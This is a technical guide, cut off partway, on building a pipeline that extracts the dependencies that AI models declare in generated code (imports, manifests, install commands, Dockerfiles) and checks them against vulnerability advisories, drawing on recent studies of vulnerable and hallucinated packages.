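# Checking the software dependencies that AI models declare in generated code for known vulnerabilities

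## What is being checked, and the stages of the check

Software composition analysis (SCA) identifies the third-party components of a piece of software and checks them against records of known vulnerabilities. Development teams normally run it on projects that people have written and installed, but it can also run on code that an AI model has just generated. This code usually imports outside packages, may give version numbers for them, and sometimes names a container image to run the program in. A dependency declaration is any text in the output that names outside software to be used. Running SCA on thousands of outputs gives an estimate of how often a model's code calls for software with known vulnerabilities.

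The check covers a program's components, not the code the model wrote itself. SCA will not find an unsafely built database query in a generated program, for example. Code can also work correctly but depend on a vulnerable component. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote correct-looking code for a task involving Python's cryptography package and labelled the import with version 41.0.3. That version installs without an error but has seven known vulnerabilities, which nothing on the developer's screen would reveal.

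### Packages, versions and lockfiles

A package is a unit of code that its author publishes for others to install. For example, Python programmers use the requests package to fetch web pages. A registry is the public service that hosts the packages for a language, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Any Python developer can publish on PyPI, and each project there must have a unique name. The name programmers use to import the code can differ from the project name. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* gives the hypothetical example of a project named "foo" that can only be imported as "bar". A common real example is the image library OpenCV, which people install as opencv-python and import as cv2.

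A manifest is a file that lists a project's direct dependencies, which are the packages the project itself requires. In Python this is often requirements.txt, and in JavaScript it is package.json. Python's usual installer is pip, and the sample file in its *Requirements File Format* lists some packages by name alone, such as pytest, and others with a version specifier that limits the acceptable releases, such as docopt == 0.6.1. Under the rules in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Version specifiers*, ==3.1 accepts only release 3.1, >=3.1 accepts 3.1 or later, and ~=3.1 accepts 3.1 or later but earlier than 4.0. If several releases fit, the installer should prefer the latest.

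Pinning a dependency means requiring one exact version with ==. It makes installs repeatable, but a pinned package keeps its flaws until somebody edits the line, whereas a version range can pick up a patched release at the next fresh install. For this reason, the specification strongly discourages plain == in packages published for others to build on, and reserves it mainly for repeatable deployments of applications.

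Packages depend on other packages, which are called transitive dependencies when a project doesn't require them directly. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook shows a hand-written requirements.txt with three lines, for requests, pandas and sqlalchemy, and a fully pinned version with twelve. The additions include urllib3, certifi and idna, which are there because requests needs them. A vulnerability in a transitive dependency exposes the user just as a vulnerability in requests itself does.

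A lockfile records the exact version of every package, direct and transitive, that an installer chose. JavaScript has long had lockfiles, and npm's *package-lock.json* explains that the file describes the exact tree of packages so that later installs can reproduce it. For Python, Cannon (2024) counted at least five competing tools in *PEP 751* and proposed a common format. The Python community accepted it in March 2025, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* now defines it. The older practice is to use the command pip freeze to create a requirements.txt, which pip's *Repeatable Installs* notes will pin every package, including transitive ones. A file called requirements.txt may therefore be a list of loose version requirements or, in effect, a lockfile, and it is only possible to tell which from its contents.

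### Vulnerability records

The CVE Program can give a publicly disclosed security flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the Log4Shell flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. Its catalogue has one record per vulnerability so that, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, security staff can be sure they are discussing the same issue.

An advisory is more useful for a dependency check because it ties a vulnerability to a package and to particular versions. GitHub, the code-hosting company, maintains a large database of advisories. Each vulnerability advisory gives the range of affected releases, the earliest repaired release and an identifier that begins with GHSA. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary package with a flaw that enters in version 1.0.0 and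 is first repaired in 1.4.2, so a project that uses 1.4.1 is affected. An SCA tool repeats this comparison of version numbers many times. It does not inspect the package's code or test whether an attack works.

Advisories usually come with a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical. Log4Shell scored 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A Critical flaw in a function that a program never calls may matter very little to that program. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, NVD staff assume the worst case when a vendor announces a vulnerability but withholds details, and they assign a 10.0 if there are no details at all. This convention can raise the share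 of "High or Critical" findings in studies that use NVD's scores.

### The check on a finished project

SCA usually starts from files that a working project already has. In a typical arrangement, described in GitHub's *How the dependency graph recognizes dependencies*, GitHub scans a repository for manifests and lockfiles, parses the name and version of each package, and alerts the owner when a package has a known vulnerability. It scans again when somebody changes one of these files.

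GitHub advises projects to keep a lockfile because it gives the exact versions in use. Without one, some dependencies may go unchecked, because GitHub excludes from its vulnerability checks any indirect dependency that it has only inferred from a manifest. For some languages, the full list of packages is only determined when the project is built, and GitHub can run a job to work out the dependency tree. Similarly, for Java projects that use the build tool Maven, Google's OSV-Scanner computes the graph of direct and indirect dependencies from the project's manifest and then queries the OSV vulnerability database for all of them, according to Google's *Supported Languages and Lockfiles*.

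Even finished projects often fail such a check. Liu and colleagues examined the repositories of 52 open-source language models, which hold the code behind the models, not code the models generated. Roughly four in ten had no dependency configuration file. Of those that had one, 75.8% listed at least one vulnerable version. This percentage is a useful reference when a study reports alarming figures for generated code, but the two are not directly comparable, because a repository's file had about twelve entries on average and a generated answer may import only one or two packages.

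### What changes when a model wrote the code

A model's answer gives a scanner much less to work with. Take a constructed example. A user asks for a small web service that downloads an image, resizes it and reads its settings from a file in the YAML format. The model replies with a Python program, a requirements.txt and a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for building a container image (a bundle of operating-system files and software in which the program runs). These lines declare dependencies:

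```
# app.py
import flask
import requests
import cv2
import yaml

# requirements.txt
flask
requests==2.31.0
opencv-python==4.8.0
pyyaml>=5.1
INVENTED-NAME

# Dockerfile
FROM python:3.9-slim
```

INVENTED-NAME is a placeholder for a hallucinated package, which is a package name in a model's output that did not exist in the registry when the model generated it. Printing a real example would be unwise because anyone could register the name. Attackers can register names that models tend to invent, a practice called slopsquatting.

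The answer is only part of a project. It has no lockfile, because nobody has run an installer, so there is no record of which releases of flask or pyyaml a user would get. An ordinary scanner could look up only the requests line in the manifest as written. That line is also a realistic choice for a model. Wang and colleagues list requests 2.31.0 among the five vulnerable versions shared most widely across models, and at least nine of the ten models they tested produced it.

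The other lines all need a decision. The flask line gives no version, so pip would by default install the newest release on the day of installation. The pyyaml line allows any release from 5.1 onward, and these releases may have different vulnerabilities. The OpenCV line pins opencv-python to 4.8.0, which was never released. The project numbers its releases in four parts, such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76, and several models in the study dropped the last part. Python's version rules pad the shorter number with zeros, so ==4.8.0 is treated as ==4.8.0.0, which does not exist either. When Wang and colleagues asked for a version beside each import, about one library use in nine had a version string that matched no release on PyPI.

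A user who ran pip on this requirements.txt would get an error message and no installed software, vulnerable or not. A pipeline that repairs the OpenCV line and drops the invented name without reporting it is therefore checking a slightly different program from the one the model wrote. These repairs may still be sensible, since a developer would probably make similar ones by hand, but the resulting figure depends on the choice to make them.

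Imports are also difficult to check because names such as cv2 and yaml differ from the packages' registry names. Here the manifest supplies the registry names, but many answers contain only a code snippet, so only the import names are available. The Dockerfile's base image, python:3.9-slim, adds a Python interpreter and a set of operating-system packages, none of which appear in the Python manifest.

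### What people use the check for

One use of the check is to compare models. Wang and colleagues ran ten models on the same 1,000 programming tasks. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, gave four models from the GPT and Llama families a total of 439,138 prompts and found invented packages in every programming language they covered. For a fair comparison, the pipeline must read registry contents and advisories as of one fixed date, called the snapshot date. Otherwise, a model checked in June will look worse than one checked in January only because the databases have grown.

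By contrast, a developer who wants to screen a single answer before adopting it needs today's advisories, including the most recent. Li and Gao suggest placing their tool between the model and the developer, where it can warn about problem components before they enter a project. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary SCA comes too late for this, because the version is already in the manifest by the time it runs. That seems a little strong, since a manifest is easy to edit, but it is right for invented package names, where the harm can occur during installation.

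The check can also test whether a model's choices change with the prompt. Li and Gao found that models invented more components when the prompt explicitly asked them to recommend some. Wang and colleagues found that telling models in plain language to choose safe versions brought no meaningful improvement, but supplying version constraints from outside substantially reduced exposure to vulnerabilities.

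Comparisons between prompts need care because the format of the request changes how often the model specifies a version. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, gave versions for 95% of library uses when the prompt asked for a comment beside each import, but for 6% when it asked for a requirements.txt. Where a version was missing, the researchers assigned the newest PyPI release as of February 2026, so nearly all the versions checked for the second prompt came from this rule. Any difference in vulnerability between the two prompts therefore partly reflects the difference between the versions the model recalled and the ones the researchers assigned.

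### The stages in order

A pipeline for checking generated code has seven stages. Each stage works on the output of the one before, and an early mistake can be hard to spot later. For example, a lookup under the wrong package name usually returns nothing, which is also the result for a package with no known vulnerabilities.

1. Sample. The researcher puts a fixed set of prompts to each model and stores the raw outputs.
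2. Extract the declarations. The example has ten: four imports, five manifest lines and one base image.
3. Match names to packages. The import cv2 and the line opencv-python refer to one package, as do yaml and pyyaml. The ten declarations shrink to one image and five package names, of which PyPI has four.
4. Choose versions. The requests line keeps its 2.31.0. For flask the pipeline must supply a fallback version, meaning the version it assigns when the model gave none. It must also pick one release from the pyyaml range and decide what to do about OpenCV.
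5. Resolve transitive dependencies. This adds urllib3, certifi and the other packages that the named ones require. Not every study does it. Wang and colleagues looked up only the libraries that the model's output referred to, so their vulnerability figures leave out whatever those libraries bring with them.
6. Look up advisories. The pipeline compares each package and version with the records in OSV, the GitHub Advisory Database or the NVD, and merges records that describe the same CVE.
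7. Compute rates. The result depends on the unit of counting, which can be a mention (one reference to a package), a generation (one model output) or a task (one prompt). Suppose that the lookup flags requests 2.31.0 and nothing else. Counting each package once, one in four is vulnerable, or one in five if INVENTED-NAME stays in the denominator. Counted by generation, the whole answer is vulnerable.

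## Sampling model outputs and extracting the declarations

The prompt largely determines which declarations there are to extract. A request for a function usually produces imports and perhaps an install command, a request for a project adds a manifest, and a request for something deployable adds a Dockerfile. The prompt's wording also affects how often versions appear.

### What the prompt elicits

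The clearest measurements come from PinTrace, the set of 1,000 Stack Overflow programming questions on which Wang and colleagues ran their ten models. Each model answered each question under two prompts. The first required a version in a comment beside every third-party import, in the form `import lib # version==x.y.z`. The second required the code and a requirements.txt with a version specifier for each dependency. The table shows the percentage of library uses for which the models gave a version.

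| Model | Import comments | requirements.txt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.18 | 6.45 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.16 | 40.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.26 | 8.48 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.15 | 19.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.43 | 15.45 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.89 | 45.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.26 | 51.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.29 | 43.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.92 | 7.69 |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.83 | 59.19 |

Both prompts asked for versions, so the low figures on the right reflect models ignoring the request. Wang and colleagues attribute this to format, because a bare package name is a valid line in a requirements.txt, whereas the comment has an obvious slot for a version number. That is plausible for nine of the models, but Qwen3-30B does the opposite, and the study has no experiment that would explain why. Qwen3-30B would rank last for giving versions if a study used only the first prompt, and first if it used only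 the second.

All ten models also named more libraries under the manifest prompt than under the comment prompt, from about 1% more for Qwen3-30B to 37% more for Kimi-K2.5. The comment prompt also caused syntax errors in some of the code. When the researchers ran a type checker on MiniMax-M2.5's answers, the first error reported was invalid syntax in 337 of the 1,000 tasks under the comment prompt, compared with 50 under the manifest prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the counts were 126 and 8. An extractor that needs valid Python would lose many of these answers, and more from some models than others.

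Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, asked three coding agents for complete projects that would run on a clean Ubuntu machine, with every direct and transitive dependency pinned to an exact version. An agent that follows this prompt will produce a manifest that resembles a lockfile, which does not show which packages the agent chose for the task and which it listed because another package needs them. They also designed a variant without the completeness instruction but did not run it.

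A study that aims to estimate what ordinary users receive should include at least one prompt that doesn't mention dependencies. Li and Gao included such a baseline when they put the same Stack Overflow questions to their models in four wordings: the plain question, a request for a code example, a request for one package and a request for five. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of Python packages that did not exist rose from 8.36% for the plain question to 37.09% when the prompt asked for a package. However, they extracted packages from commands in the generated code for the first two wordings and from the model's recommendations for the last two. Some of the rise may therefore come from this difference, so a new study should apply the same extraction rules to every prompt.

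### Which tasks, and how many outputs

PinTrace began with a dump of 24 million Stack Overflow questions. Wang and colleagues kept those posted from 2020 onward that had an accepted answer with parseable Python code and at least one third-party import. They also required the libraries to have at least one record in OSV, the vulnerability database they later searched. This left 405,707 questions, from which they drew 1,000 that cover 267 libraries.

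The sampling procedure aims to balance tasks across libraries, with a target of about N/K tasks per library for a sample of N tasks from a pool with K libraries. It picks tasks greedily to meet these targets, then fills the remaining places with the tasks that most reduce the shortfall. The balance is only partial. An even split would give each library about four tasks, but pandas appears in 142, numpy in 123 and django in 88, while no library outside the top five appears in more than 26. Tasks about a rare library often import a common one as well, which probably explains some of the imbalance.

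Balanced sampling suits a study of which libraries models handle badly, because a random sample would consist largely of pandas and numpy questions. It is less suitable for estimating how often developers will encounter a vulnerable version, since that depends on how often people use each library. Requiring libraries in the tasks to have an OSV record pushes the measured rate up, because it excludes libraries that could never produce a match. Models could still add other libraries, and their answers mention between 2.3 and 4.8 libraries on average, compared with the 1.6 that the accepted answers import. The tasks are also rather old, with 753 from 2020 to 2022 and only 40 from 2025.

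Wang and colleagues took one output per model, task and prompt, at the provider's default temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). This is a sensible use of money when averaging over 1,000 tasks, because a new task usually adds more information than a second answer to an old one. But a single output doesn't show whether the model would choose the same vulnerable version again. Vangala and Malik ran one agent, Claude Code, three times on each of 200 combinations of task and language, and it rarely repeated its set of dependencies. A reasonable compromise is to take one output for every prompt and several for a random subset, which is enough to estimate how much of the difference between two models is noise.

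### What to store with each output

Researchers should store the raw response unchanged before parsing it, because extraction rules usually need fixing later. They should also record the full prompt, the model identifier, the settings, the time, the reason generation stopped, and the version of the code that made the request. The record should include whether the model could search the web or run an installer, since access to a live registry changes what the test measures.

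The recorded model identifier should be the one the provider's server returns, which may differ from the one requested. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured invented package names in 199,840 outputs from five models. All of its roughly 40,000 DeepSeek outputs came through an alias, deepseek-chat, that nominally pointed to DeepSeek V3.2, but response metadata from the same period gave the identifier deepseek-v4-flash. The mismatch was visible only in the metadata, and Churilov reports it as a limitation.

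Timestamps matter because a package that does not exist when a model generates code may exist by the time of the check. Providers choose when to process batched requests, so Churilov knew only that each of those outputs was generated between submission and completion. If a package was created in that window, he classed its name as unknown.

Refusals need a definition and their own data field. Churilov counted an output as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. Refusal rates ranged from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini, which he had set to minimal reasoning effort to save money. As a result, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented names per package mention, 5.02%, but the lowest rate per output, 2.15%. If a pipeline stores refusals as outputs with no dependencies, each refusal will make the model look safer. Truncated answers and failed requests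 need separate labels for the same reason.

Counting the stored outputs is also more reliable than using the planned total. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 199,845 outputs, the number of prompts times five, but five of those outputs were missing.

For coding agents, the record should include both the first and final versions of the manifest. Vangala and Malik let each agent see the error message and repair its project up to ten times, and took the declared dependencies from the first manifest. Claude Code's first attempt ran successfully in 18% of the Java tasks and its final attempt in all of them, so the two manifests may differ substantially for Java.

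### Separating code from everything else

A chat answer mixes prose, code, comments and shell commands. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system to prevent invented package names during generation. Its parser tracks the context and acts only while the model is writing a package name in an install command. An extractor that works on stored text can more simply split the answer into fenced code blocks and the prose between them, then identify what each block contains.

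The best clue to what a code block contains is a file name, either in the line above the block or in a comment at the top of it. The next best is the label on the fence ("python", "json", "dockerfile"), followed by the content. A block labelled "text" that consists of lines like `flask==2.3.3` is almost certainly a requirements.txt. Blocks labelled "bash" need a closer look because models sometimes create a manifest with a shell command, such as one that writes lines into requirements.txt.

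*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) shows the effect of skipping this step. Raj and Sahu built an agent that regenerates code when it detects an invented package and gives up after repeated failures. Their first extractor ran a regular expression over the whole response and picked up words such as "github" and "python" from English sentences. It also mistook aliases such as `np` and `pd` for packages, along with submodules such as `nn` from `from torch import nn`. The agent gave up on 55 of 70 prompts. After they switched to properly parsing only the code, it gave up on 33 of 58. Adding a table of import names that differ from package names and repairing the classifier reduced this to 18 of 60. The three sets of prompts overlapped but were not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but well over half of the original failures seem to have been detector errors.

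An extractor that ignores prose will miss install instructions such as "install requests and flask first". The cleanest rule is to accept an install command anywhere, including inside a sentence if it is formatted as code, and to ignore other package names in prose.

If a model shows a file and later shows a corrected version under the same name, the later version should replace the earlier one. If it offers alternatives, such as one script that uses requests and another that uses httpx, no user will install both, so counting both overstates what the answer requires. Detecting alternatives automatically is unreliable, so it is better to keep all the declarations, record which block each came from, and inspect a sample by hand to see how often answers offer alternatives.

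### Imports in Python and JavaScript

The extractor uses ast, a module in Python's standard library, to parse source code into a syntax tree, then visits every import node. `import numpy as np` yields numpy, and `from torch import nn` yields torch. Relative imports such as `from .utils import load` yield nothing because they refer to the project's own files. The extractor also includes imports inside functions and try blocks, but it should label an import "optional" if the program catches its failure.

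Three kinds of names then have to be removed. The first is standard library modules, which Python lists in `sys.stdlib_module_names`. The list changes between versions, so Churilov used the union of the lists for Python 3.10 to 3.13. The second is modules defined in the answer itself, such as `utils` when the answer contains a file called `utils.py`. The third is placeholders such as `your_module`, which the user is meant to replace. Placeholders are hard to catch by rule, but a short list built from a first sample helps.

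Extractors often keep only the first part of a dotted import, which is usually enough but fails when many packages share that part. For example, `import google.protobuf` and `import google.cloud.storage` both begin with "google" but come from different packages. Storing the whole path takes no extra effort and leaves the choice of package to the name-matching stage.

The ast module also discards comments, so it loses any version given in a comment, as in PinTrace's first prompt. Wang and colleagues used a regular expression on the import lines. An extractor can also take each import's line number from the tree and read the comment on that line with Python's tokenizer, which preserves comments. A line that imports two libraries but gives only one version is still ambiguous, and the extractor should mark it as such.

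For JavaScript, Churilov used tree-sitter, a parsing library with grammars for many languages. The extractor needs to collect `import ... from 'x'`, `export ... from 'x'`, `require('x')` and the dynamic form `import('x')`, then convert each quoted string to a package name. Strings that begin with a dot or a slash refer to local files, and `node:fs` or plain `fs` is part of Node.js. The package name is usually the part before the first slash, so `lodash/fp` gives `lodash`. A scoped name, which begins with @ and an owner, includes the first two parts, so `@babel/core/lib/x` gives `@babel/core`. A string such as `@/components/Button` looks scoped but uses an alias for a folder in the project.

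Regular expressions are an alternative that takes less effort. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) used them for Python, JavaScript and Rust, and its Rust patterns included any name followed by two colons. That pattern catches crates (Rust's packages) that a program uses without a separate import line, but it also matches `std::`, `Vec::` and the program's own modules, so the accuracy of the extraction depends on a later filter to remove these.

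Such filters can remove many false candidates. Churilov's earlier versions had 3,445 distinct candidates for invented names across PyPI and npm. A noise filter for prefixes, path aliases, template placeholders and path fragments removed 696 of them, or about a fifth. Another 231 were strings that the registries' naming rules would reject.

Python's `ast` module fails on the whole file at the first syntax error, even if the imports at the top are fine. Many failures have simple causes, such as notebook commands like `!pip install pandas`, the `>>>` prompts of an interactive session, or a uniform indent. The extractor should move install commands to the command reader, remove the other clutter and try again. If the file still fails, tree-sitter's Python grammar can usually recover the import statements, because it builds a tree around the broken part. The last resort is a regular expression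 anchored to the start of the line. Each declaration should be labelled with the method that found it, and the results should give the share of each model's answers handled at each step. Dropping unparseable answers would have removed at least a third of MiniMax-M2.5's answers to the comment prompt.

### Install commands

Churilov's extractor matches `pip install` anywhere in a response and `npm install` inside code blocks. It keeps only the first argument of the pip command, so for `pip install flask requests==2.31.0` it records flask and misses the pinned, vulnerable package. He notes that this and the commands he does not cover may lead to underestimates. Missing packages can only lower the vulnerability rate per output, but the rate per mention stays about the same unless later arguments are vulnerable more or less often than first ones. That could happen if models tend to list the best-known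 package first.

A better reader splits the line as a shell would. It cuts the line at `&&`, `;` and `|`, joins lines that end in a backslash, removes quotation marks and checks whether each piece begins with an installer. It then skips the options, including the values that belong to them, and treats every remaining word as a declaration:

```
function install_targets(line):
    for part in split_at_shell_operators(line):
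        words = shell_words(part)
        installer = match_installer(words)      # pip, npm, uv, ...
        if none: continue
        for word in words after the installer:
            if word is an option with a value:
                skip word and its value         # -r FILE, -t DIR
            else if word is an option:
                skip word                       # -U, --no-cache-dir
            else if word is a local path:
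                skip word                       # pip install .
            else:
                emit(word, registry of installer)
```

The list of installers should cover `pip3`, `python -m pip`, `uv add`, `poetry add`, `yarn add` and `pnpm add`. It should also recognise `conda install` and `apt-get install`, if only to keep their packages out of PyPI lookups, since they come from other registries. In npm's syntax the version follows the last @ sign, so `@types/node@20` is version 20 of `@types/node`.

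The common command `pip install flask>=2.0` does not set a minimum version, because without quotation marks the shell treats `>` as an instruction to write the output to a file. Pip receives only `flask`, and its output goes to a file named `=2.0` in the current folder. Most extractors would record the constraint `>=2.0`, but an accurate record would list flask with no version and note what the model wrote.

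The table collects the errors that an extractor's test suite should cover.

| Text in the answer | Typical wrong result | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| `pip install flask requests==2.31.0` | flask | flask; requests ==2.31.0 |
| `pip install -U flask` | -U | flask |
| `Install requests, flask and pandas.` | "and"; "pandas." | nothing, or three packages if prose counts |
| `import numpy as np` | np | numpy |
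| `from torch import nn` | nn | torch |
| `import x from '@/lib/x'` | @/lib | nothing |
| `python = "^3.10"` in pyproject.toml | a package named python | the interpreter version |
| `FROM base AS test` | an image named base | a reference to an earlier stage |

The third row comes from a participant in Raj and Sahu's user study, whose sentence made the tool report "and" as an invented package.

### Manifests

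Running an existing scanner on a folder of the model's files can miss most of the declared dependencies. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports a test of Trivy and Syft, two popular tools for listing a project's components, on the requirements.txt of OpenAI's gym library. The file lists 15 dependencies, and both tools found only the 5 pinned with ==. Given the rates above, such a tool would find at most one in sixteen of the libraries in GPT-5.4's manifests. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested the same tools on more than 3,000 JavaScript and Rust projects. Without a lockfile, both returned an empty list for every project, which leads to a report of no vulnerabilities. A pipeline for generated code therefore needs its own manifest readers, or has to create a lockfile first, which means choosing versions before anyone has recorded what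 the model wrote.

**requirements.txt.** Most lines are a name with an optional specifier, but a reader also has to handle lines like these:

```
-r base.txt
-c constraints.txt
uvicorn[standard]>=0.23
tomli==2.0.1; python_version < "3.11"
PRIVATE-NAME @ URL
-e .
```

The first line includes another file, base.txt. If the answer contains that file, the parser should read it too; otherwise it should record the file as missing. The second line names a constraints file, which limits versions without installing anything. The word in square brackets is an extra, an optional feature that brings in more packages, so the resolver will need it later. The text after the semicolon is a marker that makes pip install tomli only on Python versions before 3.11. Whether that line counts depends on the assumed Python version, which should be the same for every model. The fifth line installs from a web address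 instead of the registry, so looking up the package by name may find an unrelated one. The last line installs the project itself. Python's packaging library can parse the name, extras, specifier, marker and address of a single requirement, but lines that begin with a hyphen are pip's own syntax and need separate code.

A package.json file lists the packages a program needs when it runs ("dependencies") separately from tools that developers use, such as test runners ("devDependencies"). Vangala and Malik read only the first section. Prado and colleagues argue for keeping both and labelling them, because attackers have also got in through development tools. Leaving out development packages can omit most of a project's packages. In one benchmark project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages but none of the 4,930 development packages. Keeping both with labels is better for a pipeline, since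 one can drop a section later but cannot recover one that was never extracted.

The value beside a package name may be a version range, a tag such as "latest", a folder, a Git address or an alias. An alias installs one package under the name of another. Prado and colleagues found a project in which react-dom was an alias for `@hot-loader/react-dom`. Syft reported the real name, but Trivy and a third tool, cdxgen, reported the alias, which would lead a lookup to the wrong package. The three tools also disagreed on Git addresses. For one dependency, they reported a commit hash, a download address and a version number. The extractor should keep both the name and the raw value. Models also add comments or trailing commas to JSON, which strict parsers reject. A tolerant parser can read such a file, but the extractor should record that npm would refuse it.

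**pyproject.toml**, Python's newer project file, can hold dependencies in several places. The standard ones are the `dependencies` list under `[project]`, the groups under `[project.optional-dependencies]` and `[dependency-groups]`, and the build tools under `[build-system]`. Projects that use the tool Poetry may list dependencies in `[tool.poetry.dependencies]`, which has a different version syntax and an entry for Python itself. According to *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024), Syft and Trivy include only the default group and leave out optional dependencies. As with package.json, each dependency's group should be recorded as a label.

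In a go.mod file, every line under `require` must have a version, so any valid go.mod that a model writes will include them. If a comparison found models "better at pinning" in Go than in Python, the difference would mostly come from the file formats. The comment `// indirect` marks a module that the program's own code does not import. A `replace` line substitutes another module or version, and the parser has to apply it. A suffix such as `/v2` is part of the module's name.

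Maven's `pom.xml` file identifies each Java library by a groupId and an artifactId. Vangala and Malik extract only the artifactId, which is enough to compare agents but not to look up advisories, because different groups can use the same artifactId. The version may be a variable such as `${jackson.version}`, whose value is in the file's properties section. It may also be missing because the project inherits it from a parent, as projects using the Spring Boot framework usually do. The model's choice of parent then determines the library's version, so the extractor should record the parent and its version as a declaration.

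### Dockerfiles

A FROM line in a Dockerfile names the image that the build starts from, and a RUN line executes a command inside it. This constructed example contains most of the difficulties:

```
ARG PY=3.9
FROM python:${PY}-slim AS base
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir flask==2.3.3 \
    requests==2.31.0 && rm -rf /tmp/*

FROM base AS test
RUN pip install pytest

FROM base
COPY --from=nginx:1.25 /etc/nginx/mime.types /etc/
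COPY . /app
```

A search for lines starting with FROM would return `python:${PY}-slim`, `base` and `base`, none of which is a usable image name. The reader first has to collect the ARG lines before the first FROM and insert their default values, which gives `python:3.9-slim`. An ARG with no default leaves the image unresolved, because the user supplies the value at build time.

The file is a multi-stage build. Each FROM starts a new stage, and AS names it. A later stage can start from an earlier one, so the parser keeps a list of stage names and checks it before treating a name as an image. It should also skip `scratch`, Docker's name for an empty starting point, and options such as `--platform`. The COPY line copies a single file from a second outside image, nginx:1.25. This image is also a declaration, but the rest of its contents don't end up in the built image, so it needs a different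 label from the base image.

By default, Docker outputs the last stage. Here that stage builds on `base` and includes flask and requests, but not pytest, which is installed only in the test stage. The RUN lines go to the same parser as other install commands, with the stage as an extra field. If a RUN line contains `pip install -r requirements.txt` and the answer includes that file, the parser should link the two so that it doesn't record the packages twice.

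### The whole extractor

With these readers in place, the main routine is short:

```
function extract(output):
    if output.status is not "answered":
        return []                          # the status stays on record

    files, commands = split_answer(output.text)
    files = keep_last_version_of_each(files)
    local = module_names(files)
    found = []

    for file in files:
        if file is source code:
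            found += imports(file, local)  # tree, repair, then regex
        else if file is a manifest:
            found += entries(file, files)  # follows -r includes
        else if file is a Dockerfile:
            images, run_lines = read_dockerfile(file)
            found += images
            commands += run_lines

    for line in commands:
        found += install_targets(line)

    return found                           # duplicates stay in
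```

Each item should record the raw text, the kind of declaration, the file and line, the name, the version specifier as written, any extras, marker, group or stage, and the method that found it. The routine keeps duplicates, such as cv2 and opencv-python in the earlier web-service answer, because merging them requires matching import names to package names.

### When the imports and the manifest disagree

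After that match, a pipeline can compare the declared packages with the imported ones. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) found that 13% of projects built by coding agents did not declare every package they imported. The missing JavaScript packages included body-parser, ws and dotenv. Some omissions do no harm, because the package manager installs the missing package anyway as a dependency of another. Express, for example, depends on body-parser.

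A manifest may also list packages that the code never imports. Vangala and Malik call these phantom dependencies and detect them by running the program and recording which files it opens. This covers only the path the program took on that run. Comparing the manifest with the code's imports can also miss packages that the program uses without importing them directly. For example, a web server such as gunicorn starts from the command line, and a database driver may load because its name appears in a connection string.

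A vulnerability check should include both undeclared imports and unused manifest lines. The user will have to install an undeclared import once the program fails, and pip will install a package listed in the manifest even if the code never uses it. INVENTED-NAME in the earlier example is an unused manifest line. The version should come from the manifest if it gives one. When an import comment, a command and a manifest give different versions of one package, the pipeline has to choose by a fixed order, and the manifest is the natural first choice if the answer tells the user to install from it. The results should include the number of such conflicts.

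### Declarations that are not packages

Generated code can also depend on outside software without using a package manager, such as when a web page loads a script from a URL or a build configuration calls a plugin. Li and Gao designed their tool, SSCGuard, to find these dependencies too. It turned 104,782 coding questions into 419,128 prompts, using the four wordings described above. Another 20,010 prompts asked for configuration files for GitHub Actions, a continuous integration (CI) service that builds and tests code automatically.

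A CI configuration names its plugins in lines such as `uses: actions/checkout@v4`, which gives a GitHub account, a repository and a version. SSCGuard extracted these lines and checked on GitHub whether the repository and version existed. Between 70% and 96% of the plugins, depending on the model, did not exist. Among the scripts and other resources that models loaded by URL, 13% to 23% were missing from their servers. The tool also compared script versions with a list from retire.js, a project that tracks flaws in 64 popular JavaScript libraries. It found that 4.6% to 7.0% had a known vulnerability. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, all far behind current ones, so these rates are out of date, but the places to look for declarations are the same.

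Some of the URLs also declare packages. Content delivery networks such as jsDelivr and UNPKG serve files directly from npm packages, and the URL path contains the package name and often the version, as in `axios@0.21.1`. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 invented npm packages per model in such URLs. An extractor can convert these paths into ordinary npm declarations with a few lines of code. These declarations are especially useful because they often give an exact version.

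PHP package names have two parts, vendor and package, and a name with only one part matches nothing in the registry. In SSCGuard's results, 61% of GPT-4o-mini's PHP answers had an incomplete name when the prompt asked for a single package, against 5% for the plain question. Li and Gao counted these as hallucinated packages and give them as the main reason for PHP's high rate. The extractor should label a one-part PHP name as incomplete, because leaving out the vendor of a real package is a different mistake from inventing a package, and the two are no longer easy to separate after extraction.

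## Matching names to packages, and handling names the registry does not know

An extractor returns package names from install commands and manifests, and module names from import statements. pip or npm looks up package names as written, but a module may come from a package with a different name. Advisories list packages, so the pipeline has to convert module names to package names before looking them up. A wrong conversion can make a real dependency look invented, or send the lookup to an unrelated package that has no advisories.

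### Normalizing the spelling

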